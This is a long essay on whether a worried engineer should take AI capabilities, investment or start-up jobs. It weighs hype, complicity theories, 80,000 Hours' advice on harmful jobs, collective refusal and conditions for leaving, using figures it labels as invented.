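*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* supports telling people what models can and can't do, despite the risk of acceleration, and is especially positive about agents built from language models. People can read the steps such an agent takes and the results it passes between them. If publicity leads developers to build such agents rather than systems whose inner steps no one can understand, it could make AI safer even while speeding up its development. The argument is stronger for reports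 of what agents can do than for instructions for building them, and it depends on developers keeping the steps readable.

### Publicity that slows AI down

Attention can also bring regulation. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis reports that Bengio, who had signed both, addressed the US Senate twice that year, and that in September European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement's words about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. The following year, Bareis adds, the Commission made Bengio a chair for drafting its code of practice on general-purpose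 AI.

The Center for AI Safety also helped write SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and made large developers legally liable for catastrophic harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. None of the labs had paused after the open letter either. Publicity gave people who feared AI access to politicians, but it did not win them the rule they most wanted in California. It is hard to say how much of that access came from the letters and how much from ChatGPT, which had already made politicians curious.

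Bareis thinks this attention did damage because talk of extinction displaced questions about misinformation and about a few companies' control over models and data. That is a reasonable complaint for someone who expects no catastrophe. The engineer believes one is possible, so she would think the letters drew attention to the right problem, though she could still agree that the other questions matter.

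Inflated claims may accidentally slow AI down if they disappoint investors. Funding for AI research fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as AI winters, after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Thais gives the more recent example of self-driving cars. Elon Musk said in 2015 that they were almost a solved problem, and in 2017 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were possible right away. When the cars failed to arrive, some commentators concluded that the technology was making no progress.

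A publicist can't rely on a later slump to cancel out the harm of hype. Suppose hype raises spending on AI by 10% for three years, and disappointment then lowers it by 30% for one year. Total spending is the same as it would have been without the hype, but the labs get the extra money first. If transformative AI arrives before the slump, the cut comes too late to delay it. Data centres built during the boom also remain afterwards, and labs that survive can rent them cheaply.

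### Warnings as advertising

People who warn about AI also publicise it. Bareis notes that in December 2022 Musk told his followers that ChatGPT was "scary good" and that dangerously strong AI was not far off. An investor could read that as a reason for caution or as a reason to invest. A few months later Musk signed the letter calling for a pause, and in the same year he launched his own AI lab, xAI.

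The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AGI was close wanted to slow AI down but gave the labs "essentially free publicity". Because they sounded independent of the companies and had influence in Washington, he says, they helped persuade investors that the labs were worth fortunes and the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus thinks this partly explains a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, rebuffed him and made a deal with Altman, whose contract Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus also fears that when real AGI arrives, people will ignore the warnings because they have heard false alarms before.

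Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and thinks that even 10 to 20 years would not be long. Part of his objection is that the predictions were wrong. In the summer of 2025 he listed failures of language models, such as breaking the rules of chess and miscounting letters, and found it laughable that anyone expected developers to solve all such problems within three years. That part of his case looks weaker after METR's findings about the pace of research at Anthropic. But his point about publicity doesn't depend on the predictions being wrong, because accurate warnings can also advertise a product.

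A reply to this kind of argument, from another forum discussion, is that the hype that matters reaches large investors and military officers, who pay more attention to companies' sales presentations than to academics online or protesters. They are used to a technology industry in which losing market share is worse than losing an investment, so fear of missing the next big thing is enough to make them spend, without stories about killer machines. This is convincing about investors, and it fits well with Google's reaction to Bing and the revenue that labs can now show.

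It is less convincing about governments. Officials have reason to discount a company's claim that its product will decide the fate of nations, but less reason to discount the same claim from a worried scientist with nothing to sell. Warnings may also have drawn some people into building AI, since the safety-minded founders of the leading labs might otherwise have chosen other work. This is better support for Marcus than his story about Hegseth, in which he claims only that hype was perhaps part of the cause.

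Another version of the charge is that the labs themselves issue warnings in order to sell. Technology companies' opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against this, because they would have had little reason to fight a bill that grew out of talk of catastrophe if such talk were only good advertising. But they could like the attention and still dislike the law, so the episode shows only that warnings can hurt them as well as help them.

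Suppose a campaign warning about AI attracts an extra $70 million to the field in a year. That is about 0.01% of the $725 billion used earlier for total spending, so suppose it also makes the year's progress 0.01% faster, which causes about 8,000 expected deaths. The campaign prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if it also adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a law that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A serious campaign could plausibly do much better than that, but a careless one that mostly excites investors could do more harm than good.

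Bareis recommends ignoring people who spread hype, or denying them a platform, because even criticism brings them more attention. That might work against an empty promise, but it is poor advice for someone who thinks the danger is real, since she would have to stop warning people about it.

### A test for harmful publicity

The harm a piece of publicity does depends less on how enthusiastic it sounds than on who learns something new from it and what they are likely to do as a result. A cheerful advertisement for an app may change almost nothing, while a sober technical talk or a frightening speech may lead someone to start a new project.

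| Publicity | Who learns something new | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement for an app that reads invoices | Accountants | Slightly more revenue for the lab whose model it uses |
| A launch announcement with test scores | Few people, since rivals watch one another closely | A little more pressure on rivals |
| A talk explaining a new training method | Researchers at other labs | Faster progress at several labs |
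| A pitch for an unknown AI lab | Investors who had not planned to fund one | Possibly another competitor |
| A report on how a lab lost control of its agents | The public and politicians | More support for regulation |
| A speech saying that the first country with AGI will dominate the world | Political and military leaders | More support for racing |

The last two are both warnings, but only the speech gives listeners a reason to want to get the technology first. Someone who writes about the danger can describe what went wrong and what rule would have prevented it, without promising enormous power to whoever gets the technology first.

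The test also distinguishes some jobs in journalism from others. *against credulous ai hype* argues that people should read a company's announcement of a new model as advertising aimed at customers and investors, and complains that commentators treat it as fact. A reporter who copies the announcement is doing the company's marketing, while one who checks the claims or finds out what the company left out may tell politicians something they need to know.

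Nobody fully controls who hears a message. Bareis found that the *New York Times* sometimes took interview remarks out of context and used them as headlines. If the engineer gives an interview about her work, she should assume that an investor or a general may read only her most startling sentence, and choose that sentence with such readers in mind.

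## When the numbers do not settle it: complicity, duty and blame

Suppose the engineer refuses the lab's offer, and an equally able person takes the job a week later and trains the same model. By the estimates so far, her refusal achieved almost nothing. Many people would still say she was right not to do the work herself, and philosophers disagree about whether that view makes sense.

### George and the weapons laboratory

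In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* abridges. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the research will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

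Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known kind, count the happiness and suffering it causes. They would tell George to take the job, since his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. The engineer can reason the same way. In the invented example, a year of her capabilities work caused 3,200 expected deaths, before allowing for replaceability. If the runner-up is keener and would get 10% more done, the runner-up's year would cause 3,520, so the engineer would prevent 320 expected deaths by accepting the job.

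Williams thought many people would doubt that George should accept, and he objected that utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He connected this idea with integrity. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that, for Williams, people want particular things that matter to them, which he calls projects and commitments. A father wants to look after his own son, even if other children need him more, and he may also want no part in anybody's scheme to hurt people. If George has to give up his opposition to chemical weapons whenever a keener rival applies, what he does with his life depends on the rival's character.

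Williams thought it was confused for a utilitarian to justify George's refusal by counting the guilt he would feel if he took the job. If taking the job has the best results, then by utilitarian standards George has done nothing wrong and has no reason to feel guilty, so a utilitarian should give his guilt little weight. A utilitarian could also argue that George would set a bad example by taking the job, but hardly anyone is watching him. This argument is stronger for the engineer, because her friends may be considering the same labs.

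Integrity gives her a reason to refuse even if refusing changes nothing, but that doesn't establish how strong the reason is. In Williams's other case, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. Williams accepted that someone might conclude that Jim should shoot, and denied only that this was obvious. If 320 lives really depended on the engineer accepting the job, refusing for the sake of her integrity would mean losing them. But she would know what she was building and could only guess that the runner-up is keener.

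### Taking part without making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people share responsibility for what a group does, even if their own part made no difference. *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) applies this to the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. The city would still have burned if one crew had stayed at home. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* (Levine) explains that the airmen owe something that a person who spent the war in Iowa does not, such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace. We would think badly of an airman who said he didn't care what happened because his own plane didn't change the number of dead.

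Kutz bases this responsibility on participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group does together. If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese, we both intend the picnic. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his principle that I am accountable for a wrong we do together "independently of the actual difference I make". The paper also describes his answer to people who say their own part is too narrow to count. In one example, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, researches technology in a university laboratory that the Defense Department will probably use in weapons, and she says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's project.

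An engineer who trains a lab's next model takes part in the lab's project. So do a colleague who says he only makes the arithmetic faster and an investor who wants the lab to succeed. The app builder is different, because she wants software that reads invoices, and she doesn't need the lab to train anything new. Lawson (2013) would widen Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough for blame. That could include the app builder, who knows what her company's fees pay for, if buying from a lab counts as participating at all.

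Kutz's argument applies only if these people share in a wrong. Unlike the airmen, who intended to burn Dresden, nobody at an AI lab intends a catastrophe. The most plausible shared wrong is exposing everyone on Earth to a serious risk without asking them. Someone who thinks the risk is justified, perhaps because a worse lab would otherwise lead, can accept Kutz's account of participation and still join a lab.

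Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, rejects the idea that people can be complicit without causing anything. He asks how a person can be implicated in wrongdoing she has no influence over. In his view, an accomplice always makes a difference through what the main wrongdoer does. This seems to clear the engineer of complicity if somebody else would have written the same code.

But a person can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower was necessary, yet Katz thinks each of them helped cause the death. In the same way, the engineer's code helps train the model even if a runner-up would have written equally good code. The harm estimates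 subtract the harm that would have happened without that person, so they can be close to zero for someone who contributed a great deal.

### Why blame and harm come in a different order

In Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, a doctor who has worked in conflict zones and a philosopher try to measure how much blame an accomplice deserves. They separate accomplices from co-principals, the people who carry out the wrong together. In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), they hold each co-principal fully responsible for the result. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong, and her blame varies. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out their formula:

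Blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A person's responsibility depends on whether she acts voluntarily, knows she is contributing and knows the act is wrong. Her contribution depends on how essential her help is, how close it comes to the wrong itself, whether she can undo it and whether she helped plan the wrong. Shared purpose is how far she wants what the wrongdoer wants. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but has no responsibility, so she deserves no blame.

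The table below assumes that racing to build AI nobody can control is wrong. The harm figures are the invented ones from earlier, and the other columns apply Lepora and Goodin's categories to each person.

| Person | Expected deaths | Role | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor who writes a new lab's first $10 million cheque | 2,200 | Accomplice whose help may be essential | Wants the lab to succeed |
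| Engineer who trains models at a lab for a year | 960 | Probably a co-principal | Builds the model herself |
| Founder of the accountants' start-up | 120 | Distant accomplice | Wants an app that works |
| Investor with $10 million in an oversubscribed round | 44 | Accomplice whose money is easy to replace | Wants the lab to succeed |
| Engineer at the accountants' start-up | 6 | Very distant accomplice | Wants an app that works |

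The lab engineer probably deserves more blame than the first investor, though she does less than half as much harm. Similarly, Reagle considers a researcher who improves face recognition in general to be an accomplice at most, but considers consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime to be co-principals. An investor who helped plan the new lab could be a co-principal too. A fund associate who only recommends the deal deserves less blame than the partners who approve it.

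The start-up's founder and the investor in the crowded round also switch order when ranked by blame instead of harm. Both score 1 for responsibility and 1 for the badness of the wrong. The founder might score 0.2 for contribution and nothing for shared purpose, a total of 0.2. The investor might score 0.1 for contribution but 0.5 for shared purpose, a total of 0.6, so he gets three times the blame for about a third of the harm. These scores are invented, and someone who cares only about results would reject the exercise.

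The formula also takes knowledge into account. If two engineers do identical work, but one expects an AI catastrophe and the other thinks it is impossible, then on this formula the first deserves more blame, because she believes she is doing something wrong. The second may still be to blame because, as Katz points out, Lepora and Goodin also count what a person should reasonably have believed.

None of this proves that an accomplice should refuse. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. An aid worker might pay a warlord so that she can feed people, for example, but they think she should still admit that she is helping him. Katz cautiously concludes that a shopper's share in a large company's wrongdoing is so small that it rarely settles what the shopper should do. The same goes for the engineer's offer from the accountants'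 start-up.

### Harmful jobs for a greater good

The engineer might accept that a capabilities job is harmful and take it anyway, planning to do more good later. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against this in the vast majority of cases. It gives reasons for people who care only about results as well as for people who believe in rights. A harmful job can damage her reputation and that of any movement she belongs to. It can also change her character and encourage others to take similar jobs for worse reasons. If a plan looks exceptionally good, she has probably overestimated it, especially if it brings her money or status.

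80,000 Hours also considers how far the good must exceed the harm to excuse a seriously harmful act. Its rough impression of the philosophical literature is that the good must be 100 times the harm, though some people would accept 10 times and others would want more than 1,000. Below that level, the charity asks whether the harm is a means to the good or a side effect, whether the people harmed consent, and whether the arrangement is unjust or exploits anyone. If the harm is only a side effect, a benefit two to five times as large may be enough.

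Suppose the engineer does one year of capabilities work and then ten years of safety research. At the earlier rate of 1,600 expected lives a year, she saves 16,000, about 17 times the 960 deaths she causes. The harm is a side effect, because she would learn the same skills if faster progress were harmless. But 8 billion people have not agreed to the risk, and under the charity's checklist, their lack of consent is probably reason enough to refuse the capabilities work at this ratio.

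The investor who gives his profits to safety research did better in the earlier example, with 53,000 lives saved and 440 lost. That ratio of about 120 to 1 meets the usual standard. However, the charity wants high confidence in the ratio, and if safety research achieves only a hundredth of the invented figure, the ratio drops to 1.2 to 1. Nobody's estimates in this debate are reliable enough to justify a job on this basis.

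A person who believes in rights may require the benefits to exceed the harms by a large margin, even when the numbers are certain. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013), which studies health law at Harvard, gives the example of a bombing raid that would kill 100 civilians as a side effect and save 101 others. Most people would not approve it, because they think causing a harm counts for more than bringing about an equal benefit.

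The charity's rule concerns jobs whose direct effects are harmful, so it is consistent with the charity's advice that some safety jobs at labs are worth taking. Similarly, the charity says that working on a factory farm for a year to expose the conditions could be justified, and more easily if the job doesn't involve hurting the animals.

### Refusing together

When one worried engineer turns a lab down, the lab hires the runner-up and loses perhaps 30% of the work she would have done. If a hundred turn it down, the lab runs out of good candidates and might lose 60% of the work each would have done. On the earlier figures, each refusal would then prevent 1,920 expected deaths instead of 960. When engineers take the job because they think their own refusal hardly matters, fewer refuse, which keeps the effect of each refusal small.

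Functional decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Soares, offers a reason to refuse even without an agreement. Most decision theorists tell a person to consider what her own act will cause. Yudkowsky and Soares tell her to consider what would happen if everyone who decides the way she does accepted, and what would happen if they all refused. If an exact copy of the engineer has the same offer from another lab, she can't sensibly plan to accept while the copy refuses, so she should choose as if she were choosing for both.

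In the 2022 discussion of which employers to avoid, one participant wanted people to refuse for this kind of reason, not merely because the work felt dirty. If everyone who decides well declines to work with harmful organisations, those organisations lose talent. The participant suggested an "adequacy pledge", whose signatories would work only for labs that met all six of Yudkowsky's standards for an AGI project: trustworthy leadership, secrecy about results, strong security, commitment to the common good, a rigorous attitude to alignment, and sufficient resources. Labs could then see how many skilled people cared about these standards.

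The pledge doesn't depend on any unusual decision theory, because a lab that can count the signatures has an ordinary reason to improve. The participant also mentioned a weaker version, which would let people join the best existing lab if none was adequate, but thought it seemed worse. In July 2026 the highest safety grade the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave any company was a C+, so under the strict version signatories would probably have no lab to join, while the weaker version would let them all join the top-graded one.

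The argument from shared reasoning applies only to people who reason alike. Most applicants to AI labs don't expect a catastrophe, so the engineer can't infer their decisions from her own. Wei Dai had a similar doubt when critics of Jaan Tallinn wanted to judge Tallinn's investments as a policy. If worried people make up a twentieth of the candidates, their joint refusal does the lab little harm and leaves it with fewer employees who would object to a dangerous release. George has the same problem on a larger scale, because if chemists with scruples all pledged to refuse the job, the laboratory would hire chemists without them.

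### Armies, oil companies and bombs

Critics of AI jobs often compare them with jobs that most readers already condemn. The participant in the 2022 discussion who wanted people to avoid anything AI needs used Napoleon's army as the comparison. The army was the best route to status and security for most young Frenchmen without a noble father, but it spread death across Europe. The participant thought a man who cared about those deaths should have stayed out, rather than join in the hope of limiting the destruction from inside. Refusing is easier today, because a programmer has many other ways to earn a living.

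Zoellner advised people to work wherever they learn most. A critic compared this to telling someone who feared contributing to the Holocaust to join the SS and reform it, since the SS would hire somebody anyway. Zoellner replied that AI, like all technology, is morally neutral, and that it might at worst resemble a nuclear weapon and at best do enormous good.

Pauer-Studer examines Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who tried to enforce the law from inside the SS by investigating corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders, and persuaded a court to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, for misappropriating diamonds. Morgen took personal risks, but he never came close to stopping the exterminations, which Hitler and Himmler had ordered. Himmler let the resulting trial go ahead because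 it would deter camp commandants from corruption.

Pauer-Studer thinks Morgen was complicit even though he did not share the aims behind the worst crimes. He called himself a judge devoted to justice, but no judge could aim at justice in a court that served the SS. Her test is whether an institution makes it impossible for people to do the job they say they are doing. A safety researcher can apply this test without accepting the comparison with the SS. Her claim that she makes powerful models safe may be true at a lab that acts on her results, but it is no longer true if her managers ignore them and withhold the computing power she needs.

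Other common comparisons are less extreme. Responding to the charity's advice on lab jobs, a critic on an effective altruism forum said the question would soon be like asking whether to work for a leading oil company, even in a job unrelated to renewable energy. The critic then imagined that the physicist Hans Bethe had just put the chance of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at 10%, and asked who would still take a job on the Manhattan Project. In reality, the physicists concluded that the bomb could not do this.

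| Comparison | What it assumes about the product | Main difference from an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| George's laboratory | Chemical weapons are bad even when they work | Most uses of AI are harmless or helpful |
| Napoleon's army | Conquest is the purpose, and insiders can't change it | A lab can succeed without hurting anyone |
| The SS | The organisation exists to do evil | No lab aims at killing |
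| An oil company | Fuel is useful, but burning it always does some damage | AI might do no lasting damage, or might kill everyone |
| The imagined bomb test | The bomb is a weapon, and testing it could also end the world by accident | Safe AI could be very good for the world |

The imagined bomb test comes closest to what the engineer fears, an accident the builders foresee but don't want. But it combines that accident with a weapon, so a reader may object to the job because of the weapon rather than the 10% risk. A better comparison would be a power station that could supply the whole world cheaply but had a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere. Most people would refuse to switch it on but want its safety engineers to keep working.

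The charity's writer replied that releasing greenhouse gases and developing nuclear weapons are broadly harmful, while it is unclear whether advances in AI are. The writer also thought a careful lab had a good chance of greatly reducing existential risk. The critic answered that AI built by present methods looks impossible to control, and that the companies should show otherwise before anyone counts the good they might do. They disagree about the facts. If the critic is right about control, no lab today can provide the benefits of careful AI, however good its intentions.

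### Whether to shame people who take these jobs

In a 2025 forum discussion, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller urged people who fear AI to call those who build, fund and defend it evil, and to shun them. He argued that people naturally judge other people rather than abstract forces such as competition, just as a parent whose child is in danger denounces whoever is responsible. Miller thinks that if those who warn of extinction stay friendly with the engineers, the public will conclude that the warnings aren't serious. He would also condemn and shun safety staff at the labs, whose work he considers a performance, but would welcome them back if they left and told the public what they had seen.

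An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities called this unhelpful. The employee thought most lab workers range from ordinary people with a vague story about doing good to principled people trying hard to improve the world. On this view, taking the job usually breaks no duty, because these people don't believe it does the harm Miller expects. The employee would reserve moral criticism for particular acts, such as breaking a company's commitments or hiding one's real beliefs to win favour.

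Others in the discussion replied that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility. Someone who works hard for a company and then finds that it has been defrauding its customers should help put things right, even if he suspected nothing. The employee agreed that it was reasonable to accuse lab workers of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious failing, but thought most people would fail in the same way.

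Miller compared the labs with the tobacco industry, whose products kill about 8 million people a year, while superintelligence could kill 8 billion. He thought tobacco workers seem worse only because campaigners have spent decades stigmatizing their industry. He also pointed out that lab employees can hardly claim not to know of the danger, since their own chief executives talk about it. This is a good reply to people who plead ignorance, but a weaker one to those who have studied the arguments and honestly find them unconvincing, because a person can be wrong without being careless.

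Several people who shared Miller's fears wanted to condemn the work without calling the workers evil. One argued that calling them evil ends conversations and makes it harder for someone to change their mind gradually. Miller replied that ten years of polite conversation had failed while salaries rose into the millions. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, wrote in the thread that a comparison with Eichmann made them less willing to talk to people who held such views.

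Stigma might still deter people from joining AI labs, as it probably has with tobacco companies. But it works best on those who care what Miller's side thinks of them, who are mostly people already worried about AI. A lab could lose its most cautious applicants first and keep those who find the fear absurd. Stigma also took decades to affect the tobacco industry, and Miller doesn't expect to have that long. Criticism of a particular job or decision avoids some of these problems, because an engineer can stop doing what her critics object to more easily than she can convince them she isn't evil.

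### A one-in-four chance of a terrible mistake

The Anthropic employee defends colleagues who foresee no harm, but that defence doesn't cover the employee's own case. The employee believes capabilities work at Anthropic reduces existential risk on balance, but sees around a 25% chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. The employee also thinks capabilities work at other labs is probably quite bad for the world.

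A consequentialist can defend taking the job at those odds. Suppose the employee's career lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a million if the employee is right, and raises it by the same amount if not. On average it lowers the risk by one in two million (0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5), which saves 4,000 expected lives. Refusing the job would also carry a risk, a 75% chance of losing that benefit. But if being wrong does three times as much harm as being right does good, the average benefit is zero, and a safer job that does any good would be better.

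The defence also depends on the 25% chance of a mistake, which is a guess by someone Anthropic pays. 80,000 Hours recommends special caution when a person stands to gain from the harmful option. If the true chance is 50%, the benefit in the example disappears. The employee deserves credit for stating the doubt openly, but doing so doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

People who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will be harder to persuade. Gardner says the underlying disagreement is about whether a person should pay more attention to her own wrongs than to other people's. He thinks that fundamentally she should not, though she is usually better placed to prevent her own. In the example, the expected good is three times the expected harm, so anyone who gives the harm she causes more than three times the weight of the good she does should refuse. The ratio is also far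 below the 100 to 1 that would excuse a serious harm on 80,000 Hours' rough reading, and the people at risk have not consented.

The odds also stay the same however many employees accept them. If a thousand people took independent gambles like this one, about 750 would do good and 250 would do harm, and the total would almost certainly be good. But Anthropic's employees are mostly making the same bet, that the world is safer with their company at the frontier, and if that is wrong, it is wrong for nearly all of them.

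## Taking the job, setting conditions and leaving

The engineer has to answer three employers while philosophers still disagree about complicity, but she can work through the offers in a sensible order. She finds out what each job involves, estimates its harm and benefit as ranges, and checks whether it breaks a moral limit she accepts. Then she compares it with the best job she could get elsewhere. If she still wants to accept, she writes down what would make her leave and sets dates to check whether any of it has happened.

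### Finding out what the job involves

She can ask the lab's hiring manager what the last person in the job did in the past month, who used the results, and who could move her to another team. "Training the next model" might mean choosing data for one run or improving software that the lab will use for every later model. She can also ask whether the lab would hire her for security instead, and it may agree if it wants her badly.

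The fund can give her a list of the companies it has backed in the past two years, and she can count how many train general models. This matters because in the earlier examples the same $10 million caused from 44 to 2,200 expected deaths, depending on who received it. At the start-up, she should ask who the largest customers are and whether the company plans to publish general agent software. A few phone calls to ask these questions may improve her estimates more than another week of work on the harm formula.

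### The three offers worked through

Most of the good she could do would come from later safety research, which saves 1,600 expected lives a year in the earlier examples, so it matters a lot how soon a safety organisation would hire her. Suppose she plans five years ahead. A year at the lab causes 960 expected deaths and a year at the start-up causes 6. Unless stated otherwise, the fund is looking for new AI labs, she finds one that the partners would have missed (2,200 deaths), and she learns nothing at the fund that a safety organisation wants. If she refuses all three offers, she takes a software job outside AI until a safety organisation hires her.

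The table gives net expected lives saved over the five years. All the inputs are invented.

| Assumptions | Lab | Fund | Start-up | Refuse all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups would hire her after one year at the lab, or three years in any other software job | 5,440 | −2,200 | 3,182 | 3,200 |
| Safety groups will never hire her, and the fund's partners listen to her | −4,800 | 2,475 | −30 | 0 |
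| Safety groups would hire her after one year at the lab or the start-up, or two years in other software jobs | 5,440 | −2,200 | 6,394 | 4,800 |
| A safety group would hire her now | 5,440 | −2,200 | 6,394 | 8,000 |

Taking the lab job is best if it is by far the fastest way into safety research. Four years of research save 6,400 lives, or 5,440 after subtracting the 960. But this result depends on the input she knows least about, the risk added by losing a year. As that risk rises from 0.1 to 5 percentage points, the range used earlier, the net number of lives saved falls from 6,304 to 1,600. Above about 3.3 points, she would do better to refuse the job.

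Taking the lab job may also cross a moral limit. Compared with an ordinary software job, it lets her start research two years earlier, which saves 3,200 more lives but leads to 960 deaths. That is about 3.3 lives saved for each one lost, and the people she puts at risk have not agreed to it. By 80,000 Hours' checklist for harmful jobs, she should probably turn the job down, though someone who judges only by results would accept it.

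The fund is the best choice if she can change what the partners do. The figure of 2,475 assumes a one-in-four chance each year that she persuades them to back an application company instead of writing the first cheque for a new lab. Each such switch prevents 1,980 deaths (2,200 − 220). Few associates have that much influence, so she could ask the partners to name an investment that an associate stopped.

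If a group that tests models values what she would learn at the start-up, the start-up is the best offer. This result is also the most stable, because even at 5 points of risk per lost year, her year there causes only 30 deaths. If she would learn no faster there than in other software jobs, the difference between taking the job and refusing every offer is within 18 lives. The guesses in this debate are too rough for a difference that small to guide her choice, so she might as well decide based on the pay and the colleagues.

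She should refuse all three if a safety group would hire her now, because she could spend that time doing research instead of preparing for it. She should therefore apply to several such groups before she accepts anything. Applying takes a few days, and she will learn from the replies which of these situations she is in.

The table leaves out donations because including them could justify almost anything. At the earlier rates, a $180,000 donation would offset a year at the lab. She could reasonably count money she has already given and ignore money she only intends to give.

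### Writing down when to leave

A condition such as "I'll leave if the lab becomes irresponsible" is of little use to someone taking a lab job, because she can always argue with herself about whether it has been met. She needs conditions that a friend could check.

| Offer accepted | She leaves if |
|---|---|
| Lab | She is still doing capabilities work after 12 months, or the lab releases a model that failed its own safety tests |
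| Fund | The partners fund a new AI lab that she argued against, or ask her to recruit researchers for one |
| Start-up | The company starts training general models, or AI labs become its main customers |

She might review the job every six months with someone whose income doesn't depend on the company. At each review she can estimate the harm and benefit from scratch and ask whether she would accept the job if offered it that day. Fixed dates help because problems that build up slowly rarely prompt a review on any particular day.

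She can set some conditions while negotiating the offer, such as a written description of her work and a promise of a transfer to a safety team after a year. The lab may break such a promise, but she will be able to tell if it does.

### How judgement slips after acceptance

A job can get worse slowly enough that the person doing it doesn't notice. Some people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that lab employees may change their minds about the risks of AI because of the people around them, without hearing any good argument. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading labs seem at least somewhat concerned about the risks, and it accepts that colleagues might improve a newcomer's beliefs.

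The engineer can tell the difference more easily if she writes down, before her first day, how likely she thinks a catastrophe is and why. If her estimate falls from 20% to 5% in a year, she should be able to name the argument or experiment that moved it. If all she can say is that her colleagues seem sensible, she has probably just got used to the place. Another warning sign is starting to see rivals as the main danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead (Mills 2026, *Scoop*).

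A safety job can also turn into product work, usually gradually, as the safety team spends a fortnight helping with a late launch and is soon needed for another. In the earlier comparison, a safety researcher at a lab saved a net 1,600 expected lives a year, while capabilities work caused 3,200 deaths before allowing for replaceability. If she spends a third of her time on capabilities work, the harm cancels the good, since two-thirds of 1,600 and one-third of 3,200 are both about 1,070. She could track how close she is to that point by recording each month how she spent her hours.

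Career capital, the skills and contacts she could use later, can become a permanent excuse for staying. She might join to learn how to run a large training job, learn it within a year, and then decide she needs experience leading a team. Suppose a safety group would have hired her at the start and transformative AI is three years away. A year at the lab leaves two years for safety research, so the lab would have to make her 80% more productive to make up for the lost year and the harm. If transformative AI were ten years away, an 18% gain would be enough.

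Coxon told a Stanford audience in November that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at the labs before AI took over its own improvement (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, someone who still has to learn the skills will have almost no time to use them.

80,000 Hours recommends that employees stay in close contact with people outside the company who work on catastrophic risks and will help them think about whether to stay. A researcher might spend part of her working time with an outside safety group. The charity also advises employees to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, to notice when their work might lead to harmful hype, and to avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make quitting very hard. For the engineer, that could mean living on much less than the lab pays her,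 so that she can afford a year without a salary.

### Shares and silence

AI labs pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, only after they have stayed for a set time. Coxon, who left Anthropic after four months, told Axios that employees there had to stay six months for their stock to vest. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) gives an estimate that nearly 600 Anthropic employees made more than $100 million each when the company went public in November, and that thousands more made over $1 million.

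Suppose the engineer decides to leave the lab, but $250,000 of her shares will vest in a month. Another month of capabilities work causes 80 expected deaths. Donating the $250,000 to safety research would save about 1,300 lives at the earlier rate, so waiting looks right. At a hundredth of that rate, the donation would save only 13 lives, and she should leave at once. If she does wait, more shares will vest a few months later, and the same argument will apply again. She can avoid repeatedly postponing her departure by choosing a leaving date before she looks up the vesting dates.

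Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' shares to pressure them to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down when the press reported the story, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

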